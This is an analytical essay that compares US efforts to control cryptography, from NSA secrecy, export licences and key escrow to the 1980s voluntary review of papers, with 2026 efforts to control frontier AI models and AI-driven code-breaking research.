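# What US attempts to control cryptography teach about controlling frontier AI

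## Cryptography, frontier AI and three forms of state control

Cryptography is the practice of disguising messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. From the 1950s to 2000, the United States government tried to keep the strongest cryptography to itself, first through secrecy, then through export licences, and later through encryption chips whose keys officials could obtain. Most of the open attempts collapsed, though some delayed the spread of encryption. Some secret attempts worked for decades.

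Washington now faces a similar problem with artificial intelligence. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the Department of Commerce told the AI developer Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed licences to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Critics of such controls often cite the earlier fight over cryptography. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), for example, uses the encryption rules of the 1990s as evidence that export controls weaken when people can copy the controlled item. Whether the comparison holds depends on how each technology works and what a government would have to see and stop to control it.

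### Encryption and keys

Encryption turns a readable message, the plaintext, into gibberish, the ciphertext. It uses an algorithm, which is a fixed series of steps, and a key, which is a secret value used in those steps. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a survey of US policy by a body that advises the government on science, gives a very simple example. The sender numbers the letters of the alphabet and adds 1 to each letter of the message, so that CAB becomes DBC. The algorithm is addition and the key is 1. The recipient, who knows the key, subtracts 1. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper knows the algorithm, because secret algorithms tend to leak, so the key alone has to protect the message.

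A cipher that shifts every letter of a 26-letter alphabet by the same number of places has only 25 useful keys, few enough to try by hand. Modern ciphers use keys made of bits, each either 0 or 1. A three-bit key has eight possible values, from 000 to 111. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. A machine that tests a million keys a second takes about one second to try every 20-bit key, 18 minutes for 30 bits and 36 years for 50 bits.

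Using a longer key adds almost no work for the user. The National Research Council explains that the work of encrypting grows at most in proportion to the key's length, while the work of trying every key doubles with each added bit. An ordinary computer can therefore encrypt messages that even the richest government cannot decrypt by trying every key. In 1996 the council thought that 168-bit keys might already be long enough to rule out such a search forever, leaving aside quantum computers.

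Code-breakers have other ways to read encrypted messages. An algorithm may contain a weakness, possibly one its designer put there on purpose. A program may pick its keys from a predictable sequence, or a clerk may sell them. In the 1940s, Soviet agents used a one-time pad, a cipher that nobody can break as long as each stretch of key is used for only one message. They reused some of the key, which let American analysts read part of the traffic. A state that cannot stop people from encrypting may still be able to read some of their messages because of bad design and careless users.

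Older ciphers required both parties to have the same key before they could start. If every pair in a group needs its own key, *N* people need *N*(*N* − 1)/2 keys, which is 45 for ten people and 499,500 for a thousand. Keys travelled by courier or registered mail, which Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, pointed out was too slow for companies contacting each other for the first time. They proposed public-key cryptography, in which each person has two mathematically related keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. One version works because multiplying is easier than factoring. Calculating 17 × 29 = 493 takes seconds, while finding the two factors of a number hundreds of digits long can be beyond any computer. The private key can also produce a digital signature, which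 anyone can check with the public key. A shop and a customer who have never met can thus exchange a card number in secret and prove afterwards who ordered what. Armies needed this far less than businesses did, because they can issue keys to their own units in advance.

### Frontier models and their weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is a neural network, made up of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of different strengths. The model's weights are the numbers that record those strengths. During training, the model processes enormous quantities of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, the first and most computationally intensive stage takes weeks or months on tens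 or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model with further training, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, much of it spent on compute, the processing power used to train or run a model.

Training produces a file of learned numbers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single commercial disk drive. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

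Most American developers keep that file on servers they control and offer a hosted model, which users reach over the internet. The developer can turn customers away, record what they ask and withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, and the developer gives up those powers. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

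Developers can still copy some of a hosted model's capabilities through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation can spread advanced capabilities even when the weights stay private, but cannot by itself advance the frontier because it needs an existing model to imitate.

Frontier AI differs most from encryption in how it is created. Diffie and Hellman had in mind ciphers of a few hundred lines of software, which one good programmer can write, but nobody builds a frontier model alone. Once someone publishes the model's weights, though, the two technologies look much more alike, because both are files that anyone can copy.

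### What each form of control requires

The strictest form of control is a state monopoly, in which only the government, or people it has cleared, may hold or develop a capability. Officials maintain it through classification, security clearances, secrecy orders on patents and conditions on research money. To succeed, they have to learn of every independent discovery, at home or abroad, before it spreads, and be able to silence the discoverer. They also have to prevent leaks by their own staff. A single failure can end the monopoly permanently, because officials can't withdraw an idea once it has been published.

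US law on nuclear weapons shows how hard it is to keep information secret, even with strong legal powers. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making such weapons is secret from the moment it is created, even if a private scientist creates it without government funding. A court applied those rules to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that drew on public sources. According to the National Research Council, the injunction ended after a newspaper published similar material.

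Cryptographic work was hard to detect because it was largely thinking, which needs no special building. Frontier AI gives inspectors more to look at, because training requires data centres full of advanced chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China together account for about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that no one can build frontier AI without frontier compute, but doubts that limits on chip exports can keep a determined adversary from building it, citing the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. An American monopoly would therefore require some means of stopping China as well as control over a handful of American companies.

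Licensing is a milder form of control, under which private parties may hold the technology but must ask permission to publish, export or release it. The authorities need a clear definition of the controlled item and a way to see when it is published, exported or released. They can observe a crate leaving a port, but usually not a file sent over a network. US rules add a further difficulty by treating the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export". Licensing also achieves little when buyers can get an equivalent elsewhere. Congress recognised this in the Export Administration Act of 1969, which recommended that officials take foreign availability into account.

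*The Open-Weight Paradox* contrasts physical goods, which officials can trace, with software, and concludes that open-weight models "resemble encryption more than centrifuges". That seems right for open weights, but not for hosted models, which never leave the developer's servers and can be controlled through an order to one company. Such an order can still be hard to apply selectively. After the June 2026 order, Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the two models off for everybody.

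Under mandated monitoring, people may use the technology, but the state requires either reporting or access built into the product. Key escrow, the best-known example from cryptography, places copies of keys with a third party so that officials can decrypt messages under legal authority. For this to work, the state has to notice when people disable the access or switch to products without it, make those products hard to get, and protect the access from thieves. The National Research Council observed that even when several parties each hold part of a key, the place that generates the key remains a potential weak point.

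Monitoring can also be covert. An agency that secretly weakens a product can monitor its users without banning the alternatives, as long as customers keep trusting the product. A single disclosure can end that trust and the monitoring that depends on it.

Much of what monitoring requires already exists for hosted AI models, because the developer can see every request. A reporting rule for them depends mainly on the developer's honesty and diligence. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, nobody else sees the requests, and the user can remove anything the developer built into the model. Monitoring that use has to be done through the chips.

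Government review of a model before release is a form of licensing if officials can refuse permission, but it is closer to monitoring if they can only test the model and tell the developer what they found.

### The NSA's position before 1975

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, breaks codes and protects government systems, began with a near monopoly. The NSA's *Truman Memorandum*, a page of declassified founding documents, dates the agency's creation to President Truman's order of 24 October 1952. According to TIME's 1990s article *Who Should Keep the Keys?*, the government denied for many years that the agency existed.

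The silence had practical reasons. A country that learns its cipher has been broken can replace it, and the code-breaker then loses the source. The Allies read German military ciphers for much of the Second World War and kept quiet about it for nearly 30 years afterwards. In *Cryptology Goes Public*, the historian David Kahn (1979) thought that secrecy had been fairly easy to keep because governments had the field largely to themselves. Outside the NSA he found only a few hundred hobbyists, who solved puzzles with pencil and paper. Some companies sold cipher equipment to a small commercial market, but the most advanced techniques were classified and stayed mostly with soldiers, diplomats and spies.

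The law had little to do with this. Statutes of 1933 and 1950 punished people who revealed official cryptologic secrets, but did not apply to a professor who worked something out independently. Arms-export rules covered cipher machines, but hardly anyone outside government had a reason to export one. Foley (2019), in *Regulating Contested Reality*, calls the result "a monopoly in practice if not in law" and notes that the NSA had no equivalent of the legislation on atomic weapons. The secrecy was also incomplete, since the mathematician Claude Shannon openly published the theory that gave modern cryptography its scientific basis in 1949.

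The arrangement lasted because few outsiders wanted what the NSA had, but computers changed that. They made it practical to run ciphers too complex for hand work or the older rotor machines, and they left banks and other companies with large amounts of data worth protecting. Bank officers worried that a thief could tap the wire between a cash dispenser and the central computer and make the dispenser pay out the $20,000 it held on average. IBM designed a cipher to prevent this. By the early 1970s the NSA had competitors, but almost no experience of restraining them and few legal powers to do so.

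Unlike cryptography, frontier AI started in private hands. Companies developed it and sold it to the public before the government sought to restrict it, so a state monopoly would take a capability away from people who already have it.

### The cases and their counterparts

In the earliest open conflict, from 1975 to 1984, the NSA tried to restrain university cryptographers. The closest modern equivalent is the NSA's move in autumn 2026 to restrict AI-driven code-breaking research. In both cases, outsiders reached results the agency would prefer to keep secret, and the main uncertainty is whether it can regain its lost monopoly.

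The export licences required for encryption software from 1991 to 2000 are the counterpart of the June 2026 order against Anthropic's two models. Both made an American product subject to a licence because of what foreigners might do with it. Encryption software reached users as copies and the models reached them as a hosted service, so comparing the two is a good test of how much copying matters. Foley notes that foreign firms could build their own versions of American ciphers while American firms waited for licences. The open-weight models that Chinese companies released in 2025 and 2026 raise the same problem of supply from abroad.

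Proposals since 2022 to track AI chips or control them remotely resemble the Clipper chip of 1993, a government-designed encryption chip with key escrow. Both put a government function inside hardware that someone else has bought. Two covert operations are also relevant, one involving Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and the other Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard method of generating random numbers. They indicate that hidden access can yield much more than access the buyer knows about, and why foreign buyers might distrust assurances about a chip.

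The closest precedent for government testing of frontier models before release, which began to take shape in 2023, is less exact. It is the voluntary system under which cryptographers, from 1980, submitted papers to the NSA before publishing them. In both arrangements, developers or researchers show unreleased work to an agency with its own expertise and interests, and the effect of the review depends heavily on what the agency can do if it objects.

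## The NSA and university cryptographers, 1975 to 1984

The NSA lost its near monopoly on cryptographic knowledge within a few years. The government published a strong cipher for general use, and university researchers began to discover things the agency had expected to keep secret. In response, NSA staff tried most of the agency's few legal powers.

### The Data Encryption Standard

The National Bureau of Standards, which set technical standards for federal computers, wanted a single cipher for sensitive but unclassified government data. It invited proposals in May 1973, received few, and tried again in August 1974. IBM submitted a cipher based on its work for banks. The bureau asked the NSA to evaluate the design, adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and published the whole algorithm.

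DES encrypts data in 64-bit blocks with a 56-bit key. It splits each block into two halves and mixes them in 16 rounds. Each round combines one half with part of the key, looks up the result in eight small tables called S-boxes, and adds the output to the other half. Each table replaces six bits with four in an irregular way. The cipher would be trivial to break without that irregularity, so its strength depends heavily on how the designers filled in the tables.

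Critics thought the key was too short. IBM's original version had used 128 bits, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values. A machine testing a million a second would need about 2,300 years to try them all, but a rich attacker could build many machines and run them together. The bureau discussed the cost at a workshop in August 1976. Most participants thought a special-purpose machine would cost $10 million to $12 million, take two to ten years to build and then need six months to ten years to try every key. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day.

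The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough for DES, and that most of the scientists the committee consulted expected DES to be safe for at least five to ten years. A purpose-built machine publicly broke DES in 1998.

Critics also suspected a hidden weakness in the S-boxes because IBM, at the NSA's request, would not fully explain how it had chosen them. The Senate committee concluded that the agency "did not tamper with the design", but critics could not check this because the committee's full study was classified.

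The explanation came in the 1990s. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that he and his colleagues at IBM had designed the tables to resist a method of code-breaking that was then secret. It is now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker takes two messages, *a* and *b*, with a known difference between them. DES adds the same key bits, *k*, to both, using a form of addition (written ⊕) in which equal bits cancel out. When the attacker compares the results, the key disappears:

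(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The attacker therefore knows the difference entering an S-box without knowing the key. Some output differences are unusually likely. In one S-box, a certain input difference gives the same output difference in 8 of the 32 possible pairs, when an even spread would give 2. The attacker can work out parts of the key by following the most likely differences through the rounds and comparing the prediction with the real ciphertext.

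IBM's rules let no output difference occur in more than 8 of the 32 pairs, and forced differences to spread through many tables. Each table involved multiplies the chance of a correct prediction by a quarter or less, so to break full DES an attacker must choose about 160 trillion messages and have them encrypted on a machine that holds the secret key. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir broke a version with only eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer.

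It is less clear who deserves the credit. The National Research Council thought that changes suggested by the NSA had strengthened the cipher. Coppersmith, who helped to design the S-boxes, credits IBM's team, which knew of the attack by 1974, and says that the NSA gave technical advice. His account is the better evidence, though he is not disinterested. Another IBM designer, Walter Tuchman, said that the company had "inadvertently utilized classified design principles", which suggests that it had rediscovered something the NSA already knew. The NSA had an honest motive for its silence about the S-boxes, because publishing the reasons for their design would have revealed the attack, which worked on many other ciphers. But the short key did make DES easier for a wealthy code-breaker to defeat.

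### Diffie-Hellman and RSA

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published their proposal for public-key cryptography in November 1976, along with a working method by which two strangers can agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listens. Suppose the strangers openly choose the numbers 3 and 17. The first secretly picks 6 and the second secretly picks 7. Each raises 3 to the power of their secret number, divides by 17 and announces the remainder, which is 15 for the first person and 11 for the second. The first then raises 11 to the sixth power, and the second raises 15 to the seventh. After dividing by 17, both have a remainder of 8, which they can use as a key. The eavesdropper has heard 3, 17, 15 and 11, but nobody knew a practical way to compute the key from such numbers when they were hundreds of digits long.

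The paper did not include a practical system in which a stranger could encrypt a message with a published key. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found one in 1977, now called RSA after their initials. It relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. A user who multiplies 17 by 29 can publish the result, 493, along with the number 3. To send the number 10, anyone can cube it, divide by 493 and send the remainder, 14. The user raises 14 to the 299th power and divides by 493, which leaves a remainder of 10. The private number, 299, is easy to calculate for someone who knows the factors 17 and 29, and very hard for everyone else once the factors are large enough.

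The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had found the Stanford technique without access to secret material, but it still regarded the technique as classified. The agency had no law like the Atomic Energy Act to enforce that view.

### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 Joseph A. Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to warn the society that its publications and discussions might violate the rules on arms exports. The IEEE was about to hold a symposium that included several papers on cryptography. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters soon discovered that he worked for the NSA.

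His legal point had some basis. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which the State Department administers, covered cryptographic devices and unclassified technical data about them. A talk at an American conference could therefore be deemed an export. The rules exempted published information, but a footnote made authors responsible for getting any required government approval before publishing. An author who published without that approval could break the law, even though the information would be exempt once published.

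The IEEE went ahead with the symposium. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), a history written for the National Academies, reports that professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the speakers would have their universities' legal support. Hellman did so on the advice of Stanford's lawyers. *The Professor vs. the NSA* (SciLogs) recounts that he asked the audience to treat his words as his students' own while the students stood silently beside him. The government took no action, and the Senate committee found that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

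In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel weakened the legal threat further by advising the White House that the export rules were unconstitutional where they required scientists to get permission before disclosing ideas they had developed privately. It added that a review of papers before publication might be lawful with precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, disagreed, citing a court decision that upheld the rules against a company that had exported data on missile parts. The Justice Department replied that blueprints for military equipment differed from cryptographic ideas.

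A congressional inquiry made the opinion public in 1980. Its report, *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980), gives the fullest account of the period. In February 1980 the State Department announced that publishing cryptographic data within the United States required no approval. It still claimed authority over conference talks that disclosed technical data to foreigners, but by September it had issued no licences that year for exporting such data.

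### Pressure over research grants

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main government funder of basic science, supported much of the new work. In June 1975 one of its grantees, who also worked with the NSA, told the foundation that only the NSA could legally fund cryptographic research. Fred Weingarten, the responsible NSF official, held up new grants in the field while the foundation's lawyers looked for a law that said so. They didn't find one, and the NSA's own legal office didn't know of any.

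Two NSA officials visited Weingarten in April 1977. According to his notes, they suggested that a presidential directive gave them "control" over all cryptographic work. When he answered that his lawyers had already checked, one official remarked that they would have to get a law passed. The foundation agreed to let the NSA review proposals for technical quality, but refused to accept secret reviews that advised against a project without saying why. Three weeks later an NSA official thanked the foundation for agreeing to consider the "security implications" of grants. Weingarten's superior, John Pasta, told his own managers that he had not agreed to this.

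The Senate committee found in 1978 that the NSA had not pressed the foundation to deny grants, but events two years later made that finding seem too favorable to the agency. In August 1980 the foundation telephoned Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA, to say it would not fund parts of his proposal. When he asked why, the foundation told him only that it was an "interagency matter". Inman called the next day to offer him NSA money instead. Adleman declined because he feared that the agency might classify his results and cut off his funds if he objected.

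Inman told the journal *Science* that the NSA simply wanted to sponsor the research. But according to Wallerstein, he had warned the foundation in letters that open publication of Adleman's and Rivest's probable results would seriously harm national security. The foundation could not classify anything itself, but an executive order required it to refer information that might need classification to an agency that could.

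Adleman got his grant from the foundation in December 1980 on the condition that he report any result that might need classification and delay publishing it for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. MIT objected when the foundation proposed similar terms for Rivest, because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA at the same time as to other experts and saw no need for a formal duty. The two sides negotiated milder wording, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981. The White House had meanwhile decided that both agencies would go on funding cryptographic research. The NSA could now see proposals early and had a small grants programme of its own, but it could not decide what universities studied.

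### Secrecy orders on two inventions

Patent law gave the NSA its strongest power over cryptographers. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows defence agencies any applications that may affect national security. If the head of an agency believes disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year and the agency can renew it. The inventor may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation, but risks two years in prison and a $10,000 fine for disobeying the order. No court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified.

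George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented a cipher device with the help of an NSF grant. His university's patent foundation applied for a patent in October 1977. On 21 April 1978 Davida received an order forbidding him to discuss the device with anyone except federal agents. The order gave no reasons. It also required him to name the people who had received a technical report on the work, which was difficult because his department had been giving the report to anyone who asked. He worried that he would have to prove he had not leaked it himself.

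The university's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested to the NSF, and newspapers across the country covered the story. The government lifted the order in June. Inman called the order a mistake by middle managers, since the material had already appeared in open publications. The House Committee on Government Operations rejected that excuse because the law makes the head of the agency responsible. The committee also argued that when one agency has a property interest in an invention, no other agency may request a secrecy order on it.

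At about the same time, Carl Nicolai and his partners received a secrecy order covering a cheap device for scrambling telephone and radio conversations. This time Inman had made the decision himself. His reviewers had disagreed about whether the device was a threat, and he chose secrecy because he thought the agency should "err on the side of national security". Nicolai accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy and sought as much publicity as he could. The order ended in October 1978, and the inventors received their patent in February 1980. Inman later complained that the dispute had helped them market the device, since buyers could conclude that anything the NSA wanted to restrict must be good.

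Secrecy orders worked much better on the government's own people. Of the 243 orders the Patent Office issued in fiscal year 1979, 200 covered applications that already carried security markings. By 1980 the NSA had only seven orders in force. Six of them protected cryptologic inventions from the 1930s, four by the army cryptologist William Friedman. An independent inventor could avoid the law by publishing first or by never applying for a patent. Inman said that Davida would have faced no order if he had sent his work to a journal.

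### Inman's case for limits

The publicity persuaded Inman to end the NSA's 25 years of public silence. In 1978 he gave the first press interview by any NSA director, and he set out his argument in a speech the following January. He thought the government had too little power over private cryptography, not too much, as critics said.

Inman argued in part that published research could harm intelligence gathering. If an American professor published a way to break a cipher that the NSA was already reading, the cipher's foreign users would replace it. The professor would never learn of the damage, because the agency could not say which ciphers it was reading. Inman said that Congress's intelligence committee had seen documented cases of such losses.

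A second danger was that researchers might publish principles that the United States used to protect its own messages. Wallerstein explains that the NSA could not simply change its ciphers whenever this happened, because some equipment in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War and the agency was designing systems to last until 2030. Published results could shorten the life of machines that would take years and a great deal of money to replace.

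Inman conceded that academics had not yet overtaken the government. He told Congress that the government or its collaborators had already examined every idea the academics had published, usually years before. His staff worried more about where "these same bright minds" would be in ten years. By the time anyone could demonstrate the harm, it would be too late to prevent it.

He proposed fairly modest restrictions. They would cover only a "central core" of critical information and leave basic science alone. The government would have to justify each restriction before a court, perhaps a special one that could hear secret evidence, and compensate anyone who lost money. He thought no system could work unless researchers accepted it.

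His opponents doubted that anyone could draw the line. Davida told Congress that computer scientists often saw little difference between theory and application, since a microprocessor could turn an abstract procedure into an encryption machine almost overnight. The historian David Kahn thought policing ideas was impossible and would do more harm than good. A 1981 study for the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, questioned Inman's idea of national security. It argued that vulnerable civilian networks were themselves a growing threat to national security, and that federal support for private cryptography might be necessary.

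Inman was probably right that publication could destroy intelligence sources, since the Allies had kept their code-breaking secret after the war for the same reason. But outsiders had to trust the NSA's account of how large the risk was, and the agency had just suppressed a device already described in print. Inman later had doubts. *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015) quotes him as saying that he would have asked how quickly the researchers could make their systems available, instead of worrying about damage to intelligence collection.

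### Voluntary review before publication

The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in response to the Davida affair and Inman's appeal for talks. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators, the NSA's general counsel and Davida. None of them received security clearance for the work. In May 1980 they voted 7 to 1 to consider a system for restraining publication, provisionally accepting the NSA's claim that some papers might endanger national security.

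The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. In 1981 it recommended a voluntary trial. The NSA would consult the professional societies and announce the subjects on which it wanted to see papers. It would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain any changes, deletions or delays it wanted, as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Nobody would have to submit a paper or follow the agency's advice.

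Davida alone voted against the plan. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems, that a voluntary scheme could lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA could cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary. Some mathematicians shared his unease. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, Landau compared the agreement to the moment when physicists lost their freedom from government control at Los Alamos.

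In practice the NSA asked for very little. It had received 25 papers by March 1982, according to Foley, and about 46 by the time Wallerstein wrote later that year. It raised security concerns about two papers and settled both to the authors' satisfaction. In 1996 the National Research Council found that the procedure was still in use, had led to only a few requests for changes, and had done no apparent lasting harm to research.

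The scheme suited a field in which a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the agency reading them had unmatched expertise. It offered little protection against what most worried the NSA, a "blockbuster" paper containing a radical breakthrough. A researcher could decline to submit such a paper for review, or send it to a journal and to the NSA on the same day. The low number of objections therefore shows that review took little effort and was tolerable, but not that it could have kept a dangerous discovery from being published.

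### How much time secrecy bought

Public-key cryptography is an unusually clear test of whether secrecy prevents rediscovery, because GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, discovered it first and kept it from the public until 1997. In 1970, GCHQ's James Ellis showed that what he called "non-secret encryption" was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks devised a practical version in 1973 that was essentially RSA. In 1974, Malcolm Williamson devised the key-agreement method that Diffie and Hellman later published.

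The secret did not leak, but outsiders rediscovered all of it. About six years passed between Ellis's idea and Diffie and Hellman's paper, four between Cocks's system and RSA, and two between Williamson's method and the publication of the same method at Stanford. Banks and computer companies needed secure communication, the mathematics was available to anyone, and GCHQ could not stop people in California from working on the same problem.

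Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for longer. IBM's team knew of it by 1974, at least 16 years before researchers first published it in 1990. Fewer people had reason to look for it, since it mainly helped people who broke or tested ciphers, and IBM cooperated by keeping it secret. The NSA's 2026 restrictions concern this kind of knowledge, but AI may now find such attacks much faster than a few specialists did.

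The published ideas took years to become widely available products. In 1980 companies could readily buy equipment that used DES, but public-key hardware was still several years from large-scale sale. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, call the attempt to control research a "dramatic failure", and argue that the government soon found it could still control the products. A 1984 presidential directive gave the NSA's director power to approve security standards for government computers, including those that held sensitive but unclassified information. For commercial products the government relied on export licences, which slowed the spread of encryption much more than anything it had tried against the professors.

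## The NSA and AI-driven code-breaking research, 2026

In 2026 AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, something close to the "blockbuster" the NSA had feared in the early 1980s. The companies took their findings to the government themselves, and officials then reportedly asked them to stop looking for more weaknesses. The companies have confirmed only part of this, and much of the rest comes from unnamed sources.

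### What the companies and the government have said

In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet. They made the discoveries "in recent months", while testing unreleased models, and promptly told the US government. According to the companies, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and pose no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They did not mention a pause in research.

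On 2 December the NSA had already urged the owners and suppliers of national security systems, which carry classified or other sensitive information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. If anyone manages to build a large enough quantum computer, it could in principle factor large numbers far faster than an ordinary computer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body that adopted DES under an earlier name, has been publishing post-quantum standards since 2024.

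In its announcement, the NSA referred to recent discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government (excerpted in Slashdot, *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). The agency named neither the companies nor the algorithms at risk (Sabin, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, 2026). In a separate statement, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices said that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026).

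Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, called for faster migration the same day. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, another of the eight, as writing that "we were briefed on something" but could not yet give all the details. British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery, according to news reports collected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

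Anthropic had caused some confusion by publishing separate AI-generated results on 30 November about lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions on which two of the new post-quantum standards rely. Otto's article of 2 December presented the NSA's advisory as a response to those results. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses they had reported to the government were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

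People who knew something was wrong, but not what, had to guess how bad it was. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the announcement. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the administration and the companies coordinated their statements on 5 December.

### The reported pauses

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that AI companies and the administration had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The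 administration asked them to pause the work, though VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them did.

A Reuters report of the same day, 6 December, reprinted by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), is more definite. Two unnamed people told Reuters that all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's research came to a virtual standstill in November, and Anthropic's had been on hold since October, according to one of the two sources.

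OpenAI's pause has no reported starting date. The technology publication The Information wrote about it on 30 November, and on 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked for it. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds, citing the Times, that the agency wanted any further work left to a small team that would coordinate closely with the NSA.

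These accounts agree that the NSA made a request but differ on how much work stopped. If a small team was working with the NSA, the research had not quite come to a standstill. Anthropic also published its lattice results while its cryptography research was supposedly on hold, so either it had done that work earlier or the pause did not cover it. The agreement between news outlets may be weaker evidence than it looks, because they could share some sources.

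The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not answer Reuters' questions, and OpenAI referred Reuters to the joint statement. The nearest thing to confirmation came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in a podcast broadcast on 6 December that the government had decided it would determine how such research is done and "who sees what when".

### The rules the NSA is considering

According to the two people who spoke to Reuters, the NSA has shown the companies proposed rules that would go beyond a pause. The rules would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, which would let the government decide who may do it. Officials investigate a person's background before granting a clearance, and they can refuse or withdraw it. Employers often need cleared staff for secret government contracts, but the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical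 science.

The NSA is also considering requiring a first look at any significant finding in AI-driven code-breaking. This could cover more than a review of papers, since it would include results that nobody intended to publish. Its scope would depend on who decided which findings were significant. A company would have to recognise an important result before it could report it, and a model running thousands of experiments might produce many partial results of unclear value.

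The third proposal would limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms using AI. Developers of hosted models can train them to refuse such requests or block the requests themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have said that they are already strengthening such safeguards on both their internal and commercial models. But people who test ciphers to improve them ask many of the same questions as people who want to break them. Developers of open-weight models also can't block requests made on other people's computers.

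Reuters could not determine whether the NSA intended these proposals as formal requirements, how the government would impose them, or which agency would enforce them. It also could not determine whether they would apply only to the three companies or also to smaller developers and university researchers who use AI.

The legal basis matters because the NSA's authority over private research was weak in the 1970s. Classification normally covers information that the government owns, produces or controls. If officials tried to bar a company's uncleared employees from working on privately developed mathematics, they would probably face the constitutional objection that the Justice Department raised in 1978. Nobody can test that objection in court while the companies comply voluntarily.

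### How this differs from the review of 1981

In 1981, when cryptographers accepted voluntary review, the NSA believed that it or its partners were still ahead of them. In 2026, the NSA credited the AI companies with the discoveries that prompted its warning.

The knowledge is also harder to keep secret. If a professor agreed to withhold a result, it stayed secret until somebody else had the same idea. An AI company that withholds a result still has the model that produced it, and another user might get the same result from that model or its successor. Keeping the secret therefore means restricting the model as well as the people, which is why the proposed limits on commercial users matter.

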